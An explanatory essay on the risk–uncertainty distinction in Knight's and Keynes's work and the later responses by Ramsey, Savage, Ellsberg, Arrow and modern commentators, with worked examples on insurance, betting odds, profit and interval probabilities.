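# Knight, Keynes and Ramsey on unmeasurable uncertainty, and what economics made of their dispute

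## The question of whether every uncertainty has a number

Economists distinguish risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, often called Knightian uncertainty. Risk is uncertainty whose probabilities people know, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from records of similar cases, as with fire insurance. Unmeasurable uncertainty is uncertainty for which, according to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, nobody can justify a numerical probability. Opponents reply that a person's own belief can always supply the number, and the dispute has lasted a century.

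Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used a perfect die as his example of a probability that anyone can calculate in advance. The chance of a six is one in six, and he thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. By contrast, nobody can work out from general principles how many buildings in a town will burn next year, but an insurer can count how many burned in past years. If it insures enough houses, it knows roughly how much it will pay out, and each owner can pay a fixed yearly premium instead of risking a disastrous loss.

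War is the hard case for deciding whether every uncertainty has a number. In *The General Theory of Employment*, a February 1937 article defending his book of the year before, Keynes (1937) listed the prospect of a European war with the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead as examples of what he meant by "uncertain". He wrote that for such matters there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". War came in September 1939. We can't infer from that what probability, if any, a sensible person should have given it in 1937, because an event that had a 10% chance and one that had a 90% chance look the same once they have happened.

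Keynes and Knight both treated measurability as a matter of degree. Keynes called the expectation of life only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. Knight described gradations from a uniform group of fire hazards to a unique exercise of judgement, and doubted that either extreme ever occurs in pure form. A critic who finds a rough comparison for a supposedly unique event therefore refutes them only if the comparison is good enough to yield a trustworthy number.

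### Three meanings of probability

Part of the disagreement is about what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts: a physical feature of the world, a relation of support between evidence and conclusion, and a person's degree of confidence. The physical concept has several versions, but only frequency matters here, because that is what an insurer's records contain.

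In the frequency sense, the probability of an event is the proportion of cases in which it happens. The probability of rolling a six with a die, for example, is the proportion of sixes in a long run of throws. The run has to be long because a single throw gives a proportion of either 0 or 1, and neither is a plausible probability for a six. Some frequentists therefore define the probability as the value the proportion would approach if the throws went on for ever.

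An insurer knows what proportion of houses of a certain kind burn, but any one house belongs to many kinds at once: brick houses, houses with old wiring, houses on a certain street. Fires are more common in some of these classes than in others, so it is unclear which proportion is the probability for this house. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, held that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to a single person, however much we know about his health. On that view, the probability of fire in a single house is meaningless too. A European war, as seen from 1937, is an even harder case. An analyst could count the years since 1815 in which such a war broke out, or the arms races that ended in one, but the cases would be few and the choice of class would largely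 decide the answer.

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, instead took probability to be a logical relation between two sets of propositions, the evidence and the conclusion. He argued that a conclusion is probable only relative to some body of evidence, just as a place is distant only relative to some other place. When the evidence changes, the conclusion has a new probability, but its probability on the old evidence stays the same. Keynes also held that this relation is objective, so the degree of belief that a given body of evidence justifies does not depend on anyone's opinion.

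Under the logical meaning, the probability of each face of the die is again one in six, because the evidence gives no reason to expect one face over another. The logical meaning also allows a probability for one particular house, which von Mises ruled out, based on evidence that includes both the fire records and the state of the wiring. It covers the war as well. The rearmament, treaties and speeches of early 1937 gave some degree of support to the conclusion that a war was coming, and an observer could be more or less reasonable in how strongly he expected it. But Keynes thought that a degree of support usually has no number.

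The remaining meaning is degree of belief, which is how strongly a person believes a proposition, from certainty that it is false to certainty that it is true. A degree of belief expressed as a number that obeys the rules of probability is a subjective probability. The rules are that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that a certainty gets 1, and that the probability of one or the other of two mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. To follow these rules, someone in 1937 who gave 30% to war breaking out in 1938 and 20% to its breaking out in 1939 had to give 50% to its breaking out in one of those two years.

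Almost everyone has the same degree of belief about the die, except the player who suspects that it is loaded. The owner of the house, who has seen the wiring, may expect a fire more strongly than the insurer does. Frequencies for the war were scarce and the logical relation might have no number, but anyone who followed the politics could still have had a subjective probability. However, two informed people could have held probabilities of 20% and 70%, and as long as each person's beliefs were consistent, the rules of probability would have given no reason to prefer either figure. Many subjectivists add requirements, such as that a belief should match a known frequency, which helps with house fires but does little for a war with no frequency to match.

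### Expected value and betting odds

How would anyone find out a person's degree of belief? The traditional answer uses a bet, and it needs one small sum. Suppose a ticket pays £60 if a die shows a six and nothing if it does not. The expected value of the ticket is each possible payment multiplied by its probability, all added together:

(1/6 × £60) + (5/6 × £0) = £10.

At a price of £10 the ticket favours neither buyer nor seller. The buyer risks £10 to gain £50, so the odds are 5 to 1 against. This is the same as a probability of 1/(5 + 1), or one in six.

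The same ticket could instead pay out on a European war. There would be no faces to count, but a person's degree of belief can be calculated from the price he puts on the ticket. If he would buy it at any price below £10 and sell it at any price above, his degree of belief in the war is £10 divided by £60, again one in six.

The method assumes that he has exactly one such price, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ways in which this can fail. He may refuse to bet at all. Or his buying and selling prices may differ: if he would pay no more than £6 for the ticket and sell it for no less than £18, his prices imply a range from 10% to 30% rather than a single figure. Money is also an imperfect unit, since £60 means more to a poor man than to a rich one, so theorists prefer to count in utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome. And the price someone pays for a bet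 on disaster is poor evidence of how likely he thinks it is if the disaster would stop him enjoying the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end.

Expected value is used far outside betting. Keynes described an orthodox account of rational action in which a person lists the advantages and disadvantages of an action, multiplies each by its probability, and adds up the results. If one of those probabilities has no number, the person cannot do the calculation. This is why economists, who mostly want a theory of how people choose, came to care about a question that at first seems to belong to logic.

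### The dispute from 1921 to the present

Knight argued in 1921 that entrepreneurs earn profit for bearing uncertainties they cannot insure against. In the same year, Keynes argued that many probabilities have no number and that some cannot even be ranked against each other. The philosopher Frank Ramsey answered in 1926 that we can measure how strongly a person believes something by what he would stake on it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if he had a numerical probability for every event. The economist Daniel Ellsberg used examples with urns of coloured balls in 1961 to argue that thoughtful people violate Savage's conditions when they do not know the probabilities.

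By the time Ellsberg wrote, Savage had won over most decision theorists. *Uncertainty goes mainstream*, a history of how economists received his theory, describes their acclaim as almost unanimous. Runde (2021), in *Probability, risk and uncertainty*, writes that much of mainstream economics lost sight of the old distinction between risk and uncertainty in the 1960s, though several minority schools kept it at the centre of their work. The dispute has returned over AI catastrophe, for which some people publish a probability while others decline to, arguing that there are no similar cases from which to calculate one.

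### Four claims inside the word "unmeasurable"

Someone who calls an uncertainty unmeasurable may mean any of four things:

- people have no numbers in their heads;
- the evidence fixes no number;
- a rational person need not act on a number;
- a number that one person states is no use to others.

A person can accept one of these four claims and reject the rest, and much of the dispute comes from people defending one claim against an attack on another.

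Whether people carry numbers in their heads is a question of psychology, and Knight was less negative about it than his reputation suggests. He thought the mental steps behind everyday decisions were obscure, more like recalling a forgotten name than like calculating. But he insisted that a businessman estimates how a venture will turn out, and is likely to estimate how far he can trust that first estimate. He even granted that this second estimate has the form of a fraction. A manufacturer with a figure in mind is therefore not a counterexample to Knight's view. Savage's theorem does not depend on whether people think in figures, because it concerns the pattern of their choices.

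Knight's concern was the claim about evidence. His manufacturer is deciding whether to enlarge his works, and there are too few decisions like it to tabulate. The rule that Keynes named the "principle of indifference" seems to offer a probability without a table, by treating all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for the die, but in other cases it can give one event several probabilities on the same evidence, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A factory makes cubes with sides of anything up to one foot. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the probability that a cube has a side of less than half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of less than a quarter of a square foot, so if we treat all areas as equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, it is 1/8.

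The cubes make it hard to derive a number from ignorance alone, but they do not show that a person can act without one. Knight and Keynes both conceded more on this point than their followers sometimes notice. Knight wrote that if a man knows an urn holds red and black balls but has no idea how many of each, and he has to bet, he must act as though the chances were equal. Keynes, directly after the words "We simply do not know", added that the need to act compels people to behave exactly as if they had calculated the probabilities. How much this concedes is open to argument. Keynes was describing conduct, with some irony, and he had a low opinion of the habits people use to fill the gap, such as copying the majority or trusting that present prices already reflect the future. He thought a practice with so flimsy a basis was liable to collapse suddenly. Savage and Ellsberg disagreed about whether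 reason *requires* a person to choose as if he had a number.

The remaining question is whether a stated number is useful to other people. A man who sincerely reports a 20% belief in war may tell his listener something about himself but nothing about the war. But if a forecaster I trust gives a 10% chance of rain, I will probably adopt her figure, and I trust her largely because of how her earlier forecasts turned out. Knight saw that the same check was available in business. Even when a decision resembles no other, we can group a man's judgements across all sorts of situations and ask how often he has been right. Knight believed that people do this constantly, if roughly, and that businesses depend on it when they assign men to positions and set their pay. A man's record on other events can therefore give people some reason to trust his number for a unique one. But Knight held that the record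 shows his skill only within a more or less defined field of prediction. A merchant who has been right about copper for twenty years may be poor at predicting wars.

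## Knight on uncertainty that cannot be measured

Knight was an associate professor at the State University of Iowa when his book appeared. It grew out of a thesis that, he says in the preface, Cornell had accepted in 1916. He came to probability through a puzzle about profit. The theory of perfect competition implied that nobody should make a profit. If a product sells for more than it costs to make, rivals start making it too, bidding up wages and rents and cutting the price until the gap closes. Yet some businesses earn more than their costs, and others earn less.

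Other economists had connected profit with change, but Knight thought the connection was only indirect. An entrepreneur hires labour and land at fixed rates in advance and sells the product later. If everyone could foresee a change in demand, they would allow for it when they agreed those rates, and there would be no profit. So profit depends on ignorance of the future. But Knight argued that only some kinds of ignorance can produce profit, and he needed an account of probability to distinguish them from the rest.

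### Three probability situations

Knight's account depends on how alike the cases in a group are. Throws of a perfect die are alike in every respect except the factors that really are indeterminate, and he called the probability in such cases *a priori*. He argued that we know there is no reason to expect one face rather than another, and are not merely ignorant of a reason. Cases this alike almost never occur in business.

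Business does offer statistical probability, which someone has to find by counting. Knight borrowed an example from the economist von Mangoldt, in which some of a champagne maker's bottles burst, but the proportion is known and practically constant. For this to work, the bottles must be similar enough, but they needn't be identical. As a warning, Knight cited statistics of his day in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. This was little evidence about the climate of the Philippines, since the general population includes infants and the old. Actuaries therefore keep dividing their groups into smaller and more uniform ones. They can never make a group perfectly uniform, and doing so would defeat the purpose, because men who were exactly alike in exactly the same circumstances would presumably all die at the same time.

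Knight called the remaining situation an estimate, and defined it as one with "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". The manufacturer considering enlarging his works is in this position. Knight anticipated the reply that someone could count how many factory extensions had succeeded in the past. He did not call the count entirely meaningless, but he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on it, and he was sure that the manufacturer would give far more weight to his opinion of his own judgement. This guess about behaviour is not obviously correct, since a bank deciding whether to lend the manufacturer the money might well want the count.

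An urn of red and black balls shows how an estimate differs from both knowledge and ignorance. Someone who has counted three red balls for every black one knows that the chance of drawing red is 75%, while someone who knows only the colours has to bet as if the chances were equal. A third person is allowed to look into the urn but not to count the balls. He forms an opinion about the proportion, which may be a good one, but he can't demonstrate it to anyone who hasn't looked.

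### Why a known loss leaves no profit

Some invented figures make the economics easier to follow. A champagne maker fills 100,000 bottles at a cost of £2 each, and one in ten bursts. He has spent £200,000 and has about 90,000 bottles left to sell, so each of them has cost him £2.22. He has no idea which bottles will burst, but this hardly matters. If they burst independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number lost is

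√(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 95 bottles,

so in about nineteen years out of twenty he will lose between 9,810 and 10,190. His rivals know the same proportion, and competition pushes the price down to £2.22. The burst bottles have become a cost like the glass and the corks. If three in ten burst instead, the cost rises to £2.86, the drinkers pay it, and the maker still earns no profit.

The owner of a single warehouse can't average his losses this way, but his insurer can. The owner then adds the premium to his costs, just as the champagne maker adds the burst bottles to his.

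Now take the manufacturer. His extension will cost £200,000, and it will bring in £260,000 if demand grows and £120,000 if it does not. He thinks the chance of growth is three in four, so he expects

(3/4 × £260,000) + (1/4 × £120,000) = £225,000,

and he builds. A rival with the same plans thinks the chance is one in two. He expects only £190,000, and he does not build. If demand grows, the manufacturer makes £60,000 that nobody competes away, and if it doesn't, he loses £80,000.

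If everyone knew that the chance was three in four, the rival and others would want to build too. Leaving aside any dislike of risk, they would bid up the price of land, labour and machinery until an extension cost about £225,000. A single extension could still fail, but the average profit over many would be zero. Knight's central argument is that competition raises costs to match the expected return on any gamble with known odds, however risky it is, so only a gamble whose odds nobody can establish leaves room for profit.

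Knight saw that the uniqueness of the manufacturer's decision could not fully explain why no insurer will cover him, because underwriters at Lloyd's of London insured businesses against the chance that a coronation would not take place as scheduled, and guaranteed the weather in places that had no records. Knight called the extreme cases "almost pure guesswork", but reported that if the guesses were competent and cautious, the premiums covered the losses. Mistakes about coronations offset mistakes about the weather, even though the two have nothing in common except that someone exercised judgement about both.

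Knight therefore looked for further obstacles. The main one was moral hazard, the danger that an insured person behaves differently because someone else will bear the loss. A manufacturer with a policy against failure has less reason to make the extension succeed, and the insurer can't tell from outside whether he was unlucky or careless. A record of his earlier decisions is of limited help, because the pattern appears only after the fact and a working life is short. The insurer also has to persuade each customer that his premium is a fair share of the total, which is hard without a table.

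Businesses can do some of this pooling internally. A large company makes many decisions, so its good guesses help offset its bad ones, and Knight thought this was an important reason why companies had grown so large. A grain speculator enters the market hundreds of times for each time a miller does. A promoter who founds new companies expects some of them to fail. Entrepreneurs, unlike insurers, can also reduce the risk they take on. Insuring a house does not make it less likely to burn, but a venture becomes less likely to fail when someone with better judgement takes it over. Knight's entrepreneurs earn their income partly by being right more often than other people.

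### What Knight conceded about estimates

Knight's manufacturer estimates both how the extension will turn out and how far he can trust that opinion. The economist Irving Fisher held that there is only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself. Knight held instead that what a man does depends as much on his confidence in the opinion as on how favourable it is. Two manufacturers might both put the chance of success at three in four, though one has built five factories and the other none. On Knight's view, the newcomer might reasonably hold back.

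Yet Knight also expected people to merge the two estimates when they came to decide, and Knight suggested multiplying them. If the newcomer thinks his figure of 3/4 has an 80% chance of being sound, this gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The sum leaves something out, because the extension might succeed even if his figure is unsound. If he would then call it an even chance, the correct total is

(0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.7.

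Either method gives him one number, so he would probably behave like someone who knew the chance to be 70%. Knight thought so too, which is surprising because his book made the distinction between risk and uncertainty famous. When only a single case is at issue, he wrote there, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". He added qualifications, chiefly that an intelligent person rarely treats a case as completely isolated unless his life or his whole fortune is at stake.

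### Rival readings of the distinction

Many economists learned to read Knight as saying that risk means people can assign probabilities to the outcomes and uncertainty means they can't. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, call this reading dominant and "flat-out wrong". They explain that it made Knight easy to ignore because, once economists took a probability to be a person's own assessment, any event could be given one, and uncertainty in this sense became an empty category.

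LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, had already rejected the same reading. They argued that Knight shared the modern view that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities. They took his "uncertainty" to mean a situation in which the insurance market collapses because of moral hazard or adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy. Barzel (1987), in *Knight's 'Moral Hazard' Theory of Organization*, similarly found in Knight a well-developed explanation of the firm based on moral hazard, alongside the familiar one based on uncertainty.

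The passage on Lloyd's and the sentence about conduct are good evidence for LeRoy and Singell's reading. But Knight ordered the causes differently than they do. He described the typical business risk as uninsurable "because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable". On this account, the problem starts with the lack of similar cases, and moral hazard makes it worse.

LeRoy and Singell also attribute more to Knight than he said. Knight wrote that a person's confidence takes the form of a fraction, but he did not say that the fractions a person gives to different outcomes add up to one, as subjective probabilities must. He described people who pay too much for long shots, believe in their own luck and act on hunches, although he set such behaviour aside when he turned to economic theory. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*,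 therefore argues that Knight's estimates need not coincide with subjective probabilities, even if we treat probability as a matter of belief.

Some writers still defend the older reading in full. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, an essay from a European forum on money and finance, replies to LeRoy and Singell that Knight did deny the existence of subjective probabilities. It adds that rational people do not bet on most things, which may be true. But its reading of Knight is hard to reconcile with his businessman, who estimates the probability that his own estimate is correct.

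Langlois and Cosgel argue that the difficulty arises before anyone assigns probabilities, because Knight's decision-maker does not know how to classify the possible outcomes. In a market for used cars, the seller may know better than the buyer whether a car is a bad one, but both agree on what a bad car is. The owner of a house and his insurer likewise agree on what it means for the house to burn down. With a new product, people may not yet have the categories they would need to write a contract. On this view, the manufacturer's first estimate is an attempt to work out what might happen, and only the second is about probability. This view also explains why firms exist. If nobody can specify in a contract what good judgement is, a business has to find people who have it and put them in charge. As Langlois and Cosgel point out, Knight thought that business judgement was mostly judgement of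 other people.

Langlois and Cosgel's reading makes Knight a forerunner of those who write about radical uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes cannot all be listed. The text gives this some support, because Knight's conditions for profit to vanish required people to know all the alternative possibilities as well as the probability of each. But elsewhere, when he wrote that instances could not be classified, he usually meant that a case had too few others like it, not that its outcomes were unknown. The manufacturer knows what success and failure would be, but he lacks a set of similar extensions. Knight did mention events so revolutionary that nobody could have expected them, but he added them to a list of other sources of uncertainty "for completeness", which suggests they were not his main idea. Langlois and Cosgel have found something important in Knight, but they probably make it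 more central than he did.

### Arrow's objection

The economist Kenneth Arrow questioned whether Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was useful in *Alternative Approaches to the Theory of Choice in Risk-Taking Situations* (1951), a survey published three years before Savage's theorem. He complained that Knight's uncertainties had surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities, and that people reacted to them in about the same way as other writers said people reacted to risks. It was therefore unclear to him how much Knight had gained by separating the two.

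Arrow is right about how one person makes a single decision, and Knight had said nearly the same thing himself. A manufacturer who believes his chance of success is three in four will build, just as he would if success depended on drawing a red ball from an urn he knew to be three-quarters red.

Arrow's point about individual reactions does not address the insurance argument, which involves more than one person. Suppose the manufacturer wants to insure against his possible loss of £80,000. At a chance of one in four, the fair premium is £20,000. If the loss depended on the urn, the insurer could count the balls and agree. For the extension, the insurer has only the manufacturer's estimate, and at the rival's odds of one in two the fair premium would be £40,000. The manufacturer behaves the same way in both cases, but he can buy the policy for £20,000 only when the loss depends on the urn.

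A defender of Arrow can answer that if everyone has a precise subjective probability for everything, insurers do too, so they can always name a price. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia, in *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, point out that the standard economic model of insurance, named after Arrow and Karl Borch, makes this assumption and predicts that people can insure against every uncertainty. They observe that in practice private markets fail to cover terrorist attacks, large environmental catastrophes and the spread of new diseases. Insurance firms often explain these gaps by saying that the probabilities are unknown.

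This is evidence against the model, but weaker evidence for unmeasurable probabilities than it first appears. As Feduzi and colleagues acknowledge, economists have other explanations for the gaps, including transaction costs, legal liability and customers who know more than their insurers. A catastrophe can also hit thousands of policyholders at once, so an insurer might refuse to cover it even if he knew its exact probability. Conversely, Lloyd's sold policies on events for which it had no table. So whether an insurer will cover an event is a poor test of whether its probability can be measured.

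Knight's theory of profit does not depend on that test. The manufacturer earned his £60,000 because his rival believed something different and neither could prove the other wrong. That could happen even if both men held exact probabilities and followed the rules of probability perfectly. Showing that a reasonable person might have no exact probability at all would require an argument about evidence and belief rather than about markets. Keynes published one in the same year.

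## Keynes on probabilities without numbers

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes used the example of Darwin to defend his view of probability as a logical relation. He argued that when we say Darwin gave good grounds for his theory of natural selection, we mean that the evidence supports the theory, not just that we feel inclined to agree with Darwin. Keynes wrote the probability of a conclusion *a* on evidence *h* as *a/h*, so that the notation always showed what evidence a probability depended on.

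He thought that people ultimately perceive this relation directly, much as they see that the conclusion of a syllogism follows from its premises. Rules can break a complicated argument into simple steps, but someone still has to judge each step. Keynes accepted that some people have more logical insight than others, and that there may be relations no one can perceive. Ramsey later objected that he could not perceive these relations at all, and Keynes had no obvious way to convince him. But the case against assigning a number to every probability does not depend on this part of the theory. Anyone who thinks that evidence supports some conclusions more than others can ask whether that support can always be measured.

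### Degrees without a scale

The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had argued that wherever we can speak of greater and less, we can also conceive of twice and three times. Keynes replied that things can have an order without having measurable distances between them. Marks in a picture may make it more probable that a particular artist painted it, but we can't say that they make it two or three times as probable. He compared probability to similarity. One face can resemble a second more than it resembles a third, but it rarely means anything to say the resemblance is twice as great.

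Lloyd's of London seemed to be a counterexample, because its underwriters would name a premium for almost any risk and back it with money. Keynes answered with the American presidential election of 1912. On 23 August that year, the premium at Lloyd's for a policy that paid out if Woodrow Wilson won was 60% of the sum insured. For William Taft it was 30%, and for Theodore Roosevelt 20%. An underwriter who sold £100 of cover on each man would collect

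£60 + £30 + £20 = £110

and pay out £100, so he would make £10 whichever of them won. He could do this without any idea who would win. If many people wanted cover against Wilson, he would raise that premium to protect himself, although the evidence about the election had not changed.

Someone could still divide each premium by 110% and get probabilities of about 55%, 27% and 18%. Keynes doubted that such figures represented reasoned estimates. He described the rates for reinsuring the *Waratah*, a ship that had disappeared in South African waters. They rose as time passed, fell when ships went out to search for her, rose again when wreckage was found, and fell when people remembered that another vessel had once drifted for two months in similar circumstances. Each movement makes sense, but nobody could have shown that the right rate on a given day was 83% rather than 70%. Keynes concluded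 that we can infer from a premium only that the underwriter thinks the probability is lower than that figure.

This is good evidence that the figures were partly arbitrary, but weaker evidence that no correct figure existed, since underwriters can disagree because one has made a mistake. The lawsuit Keynes discussed next, *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), is a better example. The *Daily Express* ran a beauty contest with theatrical engagements as prizes. Readers voted on photographs of the candidates in their district, and Seymour Hicks was to choose 12 winners from the 50 women with the most votes. The plaintiff came top in her district, but Hicks did not give her a reasonable opportunity to keep her appointment, and she sued him for her lost chance of winning.

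Hicks's lawyer argued that nobody could calculate this chance, because it depended on Hicks's taste. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and one of the judges reasoned that 12 prizes among 50 women gave each an average chance of about one in four. Keynes thought this was rough justice. He pointed out that coming top of her district improved the plaintiff's chance compared with the finalists who had not, but nobody could say by how much. The judge could give an exact fraction only by ignoring this advantage. Keynes added that evidence about the kind of looks Hicks preferred would also have been relevant.

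Keynes believed that probabilities usually cannot be given numbers. The historian Edward Gibbon used actuaries' tables to work out how long he was likely to live. If he had then called a doctor, Keynes wrote, his prospects would have been better or worse, and he could no longer have said how long he had an even chance of surviving. He thought exact probabilities require evidence that bears equally on every alternative, as it does with the faces of a die. The more people learn about a real case, the less likely their evidence is to be so evenly balanced.

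### Probabilities that cannot be ranked

Keynes went further and denied that we can always say which of two probabilities is greater. Suppose scientists have tested three generalisations. The first has passed more experiments than the others, the second has passed experiments that varied the conditions more carefully, and the third makes a wider claim. Keynes thought the question of which is most probable had no answer.

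Keynes gave the example of a man setting out for a walk when the barometer is high, which suggests a dry day, but the clouds are black. He argued that rain might then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not. It would be rational, he wrote, to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella and "to waste no time on the debate".

Suppose a meteorologist looked up all the days with a high barometer and black clouds, and counted how many were wet. Keynes would have said that her figure is the probability of rain on evidence that includes her records. The man does not have those records, so his probability is a different one and not a poor estimate of hers. This would be Keynes's reply to the objection that the probability has a number and the man does not know it. On this view, the support that particular evidence gives an event can lack a number,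 but the event is not unmeasurable in itself, and further research may supply a number. The man would still be better off with the meteorologist's figure, which may be all that the objector wanted to establish.

If all probabilities could be compared, having no reason to think rain more or less likely than dry weather would be a reason to call the chances even. Keynes's claim that some probabilities are not comparable removes that reason. Treating ignorance as an even chance also leads to contradictions, as it did with the factory's cubes. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book would have to give red, black and blue probabilities of 1/2 each, which add up to more than 1.

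Keynes used bookbinding to explain how an order could leave some pairs unranked. He compared several books with one bound in red morocco, a kind of goatskin. A book in blue morocco is more like it than one in blue calf, because the leather is the same. A book in red calf is also more like it than one in blue calf, because the colour is the same. But there may be no answer to whether the blue morocco or the red calf is more like the red morocco.

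He then drew a diagram of probabilities as points on paths that run from impossibility to certainty. One path contains all the numerical probabilities. The others contain what Keynes called non-numerical probabilities, which have no number and may not be comparable with others. Paths can cross, and one probability is greater than another if it can be reached from the other by moving only towards certainty.

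The walk can illustrate the points on Keynes's diagram. Let W be the probability of rain given the clouds and the barometer. If the man also hears thunder, the probability rises to X. If instead he notices a wind that usually brings rain, it rises to Y. X and Y are both greater than W, but no path leads from one to the other, so neither is greater and they are not equal. He also cannot compare either of them with A, a numerical probability of, say, one half. Let V be the probability, on the original evidence, that it will rain and the rain will flood the road. V must be less than W, because the flood requires more than rain. V may also be clearly less than one half, even though it has no numerical value.

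### Bounds in place of numbers

Keynes used limits of this kind to say something definite about probabilities he could not measure. He cited a remark Darwin made about a conversation with the geologist Charles Lyell. Darwin thought that being right on nearly all points was no more likely than tossing heads twenty times in a row. The probability of twenty heads is (1/2)²⁰, or slightly less than one in a million, so Darwin had put an upper limit on a probability without giving it a value.

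Keynes observed that people often place a probability between two limits by imagining two similar cases in which the evidence would yield numbers. He suspected that this was one reason they believe in exact probabilities that nobody knows. People can easily assume that a probability lying between two numbers must itself be a number.

He also gave rules for calculating limits, adapted from the work of the logician George Boole. Suppose a merchant gives a probability of 0.9 to his ship's arriving by June and 0.8 to the price of its cargo being high by then. He has no idea whether the two are connected. The probability of both lies between

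0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7

and 0.8, the smaller of the two figures. The lower limit applies if the ship is never late when the price is low. The two kinds of failure then add up to 10% + 20% = 30%. The upper limit applies if the ship is late only when the price is low anyway. If the merchant knew that the arrival and the price were independent, he could multiply 0.9 by 0.8 and get 0.72. Without that knowledge he has to be content with a range.

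Zappia (2021), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 years*, argues that this makes Keynes a forerunner of theories that use interval probabilities, which are ranges such as 5% to 30% rather than single numbers. He adds that the mathematician Bernard Koopman gave Keynes's idea a consistent set of axioms in 1940.

Intervals capture only part of what Keynes had in mind. The man on his walk might say that the probability of rain lies between 20% and 80%, and say the same after hearing thunder. The identical ranges would not show that the thunder had made rain more probable, but Keynes's diagram does. Keynes also shares a practical difficulty with his successors, since a person who can't justify one number may find it no easier to justify the two at the ends of a range.

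### Weight of argument

Keynes also distinguished how probable a conclusion is from how much relevant evidence there is about it, which he called the weight of the argument. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight. He described weight metaphorically as the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability as the difference between them.

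Keynes illustrated this with two urns. One holds black and white balls in proportions we know to be equal, and the other holds them in proportions we do not know, so that each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases, but the argument for this conclusion has more weight when we know the urn's contents.

If someone draws a white ball and puts it back, the probability that the next ball will be white is still 1/2 for the known urn but goes up for the unknown one, because a white ball is some evidence that the urn contains a lot of them. Forty years later, Ellsberg asked people to bet on a very similar pair of urns.

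Keynes rejected the idea that weight is the probability that a probability is correct, because on his view a figure that later evidence changes was still correct on the earlier evidence. Knight used something like this idea when he suggested multiplying a man's estimate by his confidence in it. Since Keynes rejected it, he would not have multiplied the two figures, and he needed some other account of why anyone should care about weight.

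He never found one that satisfied him. It seemed plausible that people should get more information before they act, but he knew of no principle that told them when to stop. Nor was he sure whether, of two equally probable benefits, a person should prefer the one he knows more about. In the chapter on weight he doubted whether the theory had much practical significance. Later in the book he leaned towards preferring the better-known option, and gave a formula that would have this effect. If *p* is the probability of a benefit, *q* is 1 − *p*, and *w* is the weight on a scale from 0 to 1, the benefit should be multiplied by

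*c* = 2*pw* / ((1 + *q*)(1 + *w*)).

Suppose the prize for drawing a white ball is £60, and the weight is 1 for the known urn and 1/2 for the unknown one. Then *c* is 1/3 for the known urn and 2/9 for the unknown one, so the chance of the prize is worth £20 with the known urn and about £13 with the unknown one. Its ordinary expected value would be £30 with either urn. Even the known urn's value is below £30 because the formula lowers the value of risky prospects as well as poorly understood ones. Keynes did not expect a more complicated formula to solve the problem, and thought that people might need to judge directly what they ought to do. He accepted that there may be no answer as to which of two benefits to pursue if one is larger and the other more probable.

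### Expectations about business

Fifteen years later, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes returned to weight when he asked why investment fluctuates so much. He wrote that it would be foolish to rely heavily on very uncertain matters, and explained in a footnote that "very uncertain" did not mean "improbable", referring readers to his old chapter on weight. A businessman's decision depends on both his best forecast and his confidence in it. Keynes thought people knew little, and sometimes nothing, about what a railway, a copper mine or an Atlantic liner would earn ten years later.

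Keynes argued that investors cope by following a convention. They assume that the present state of affairs will continue unless they have specific reasons to expect a change, even though they know from experience that it will not last long. This lets an investor feel safe, because he expects to be able to sell his shares before much has happened. It also leads him to predict a share's market price rather than its worth. If he thinks a share is worth 30 but that the market will price it at 20 in three months, it makes no sense to pay 25 for it today. Keynes compared the professional investor to a reader in a newspaper competition who has to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The winner is the reader who comes closest to the average choice, so each reader has to guess what other people will guess, and his own opinion of the faces hardly matters.

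Someone who builds a factory can't sell out so easily. Keynes believed that such investors depend largely on what he called animal spirits, a "spontaneous urge to action rather than inaction", because they have no basis for a strict mathematical expectation. He did not think this made them irrational. He wrote that they calculate where they can and otherwise fall back on whim, sentiment or chance.

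### "We simply do not know"

The 1937 article restated this argument for critics of the book. Keynes complained that earlier economists had treated risks as "capable of an exact actuarial computation". He then gave examples of what he meant by uncertain knowledge, including war, copper prices, interest rates, the obsolescence of a new invention and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. He wrote "We simply do not know" about matters like these, not about the future in general. He did not count roulette as uncertain, or the chance that the government would draw a particular Victory bond for repayment. His denial that the uncertain matters had any "calculable" probability most naturally means that nobody could work out a figure from the evidence, since it comes so soon after his complaint about actuarial computation.

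In the next sentence of the article, Keynes conceded that the need to act makes people behave as if they had calculated in the manner of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. He asked how they manage this in a way that "saves our faces as rational, economic men". His answer was that they rely on a convention like the one he had described in 1936, trust present prices and copy the majority.

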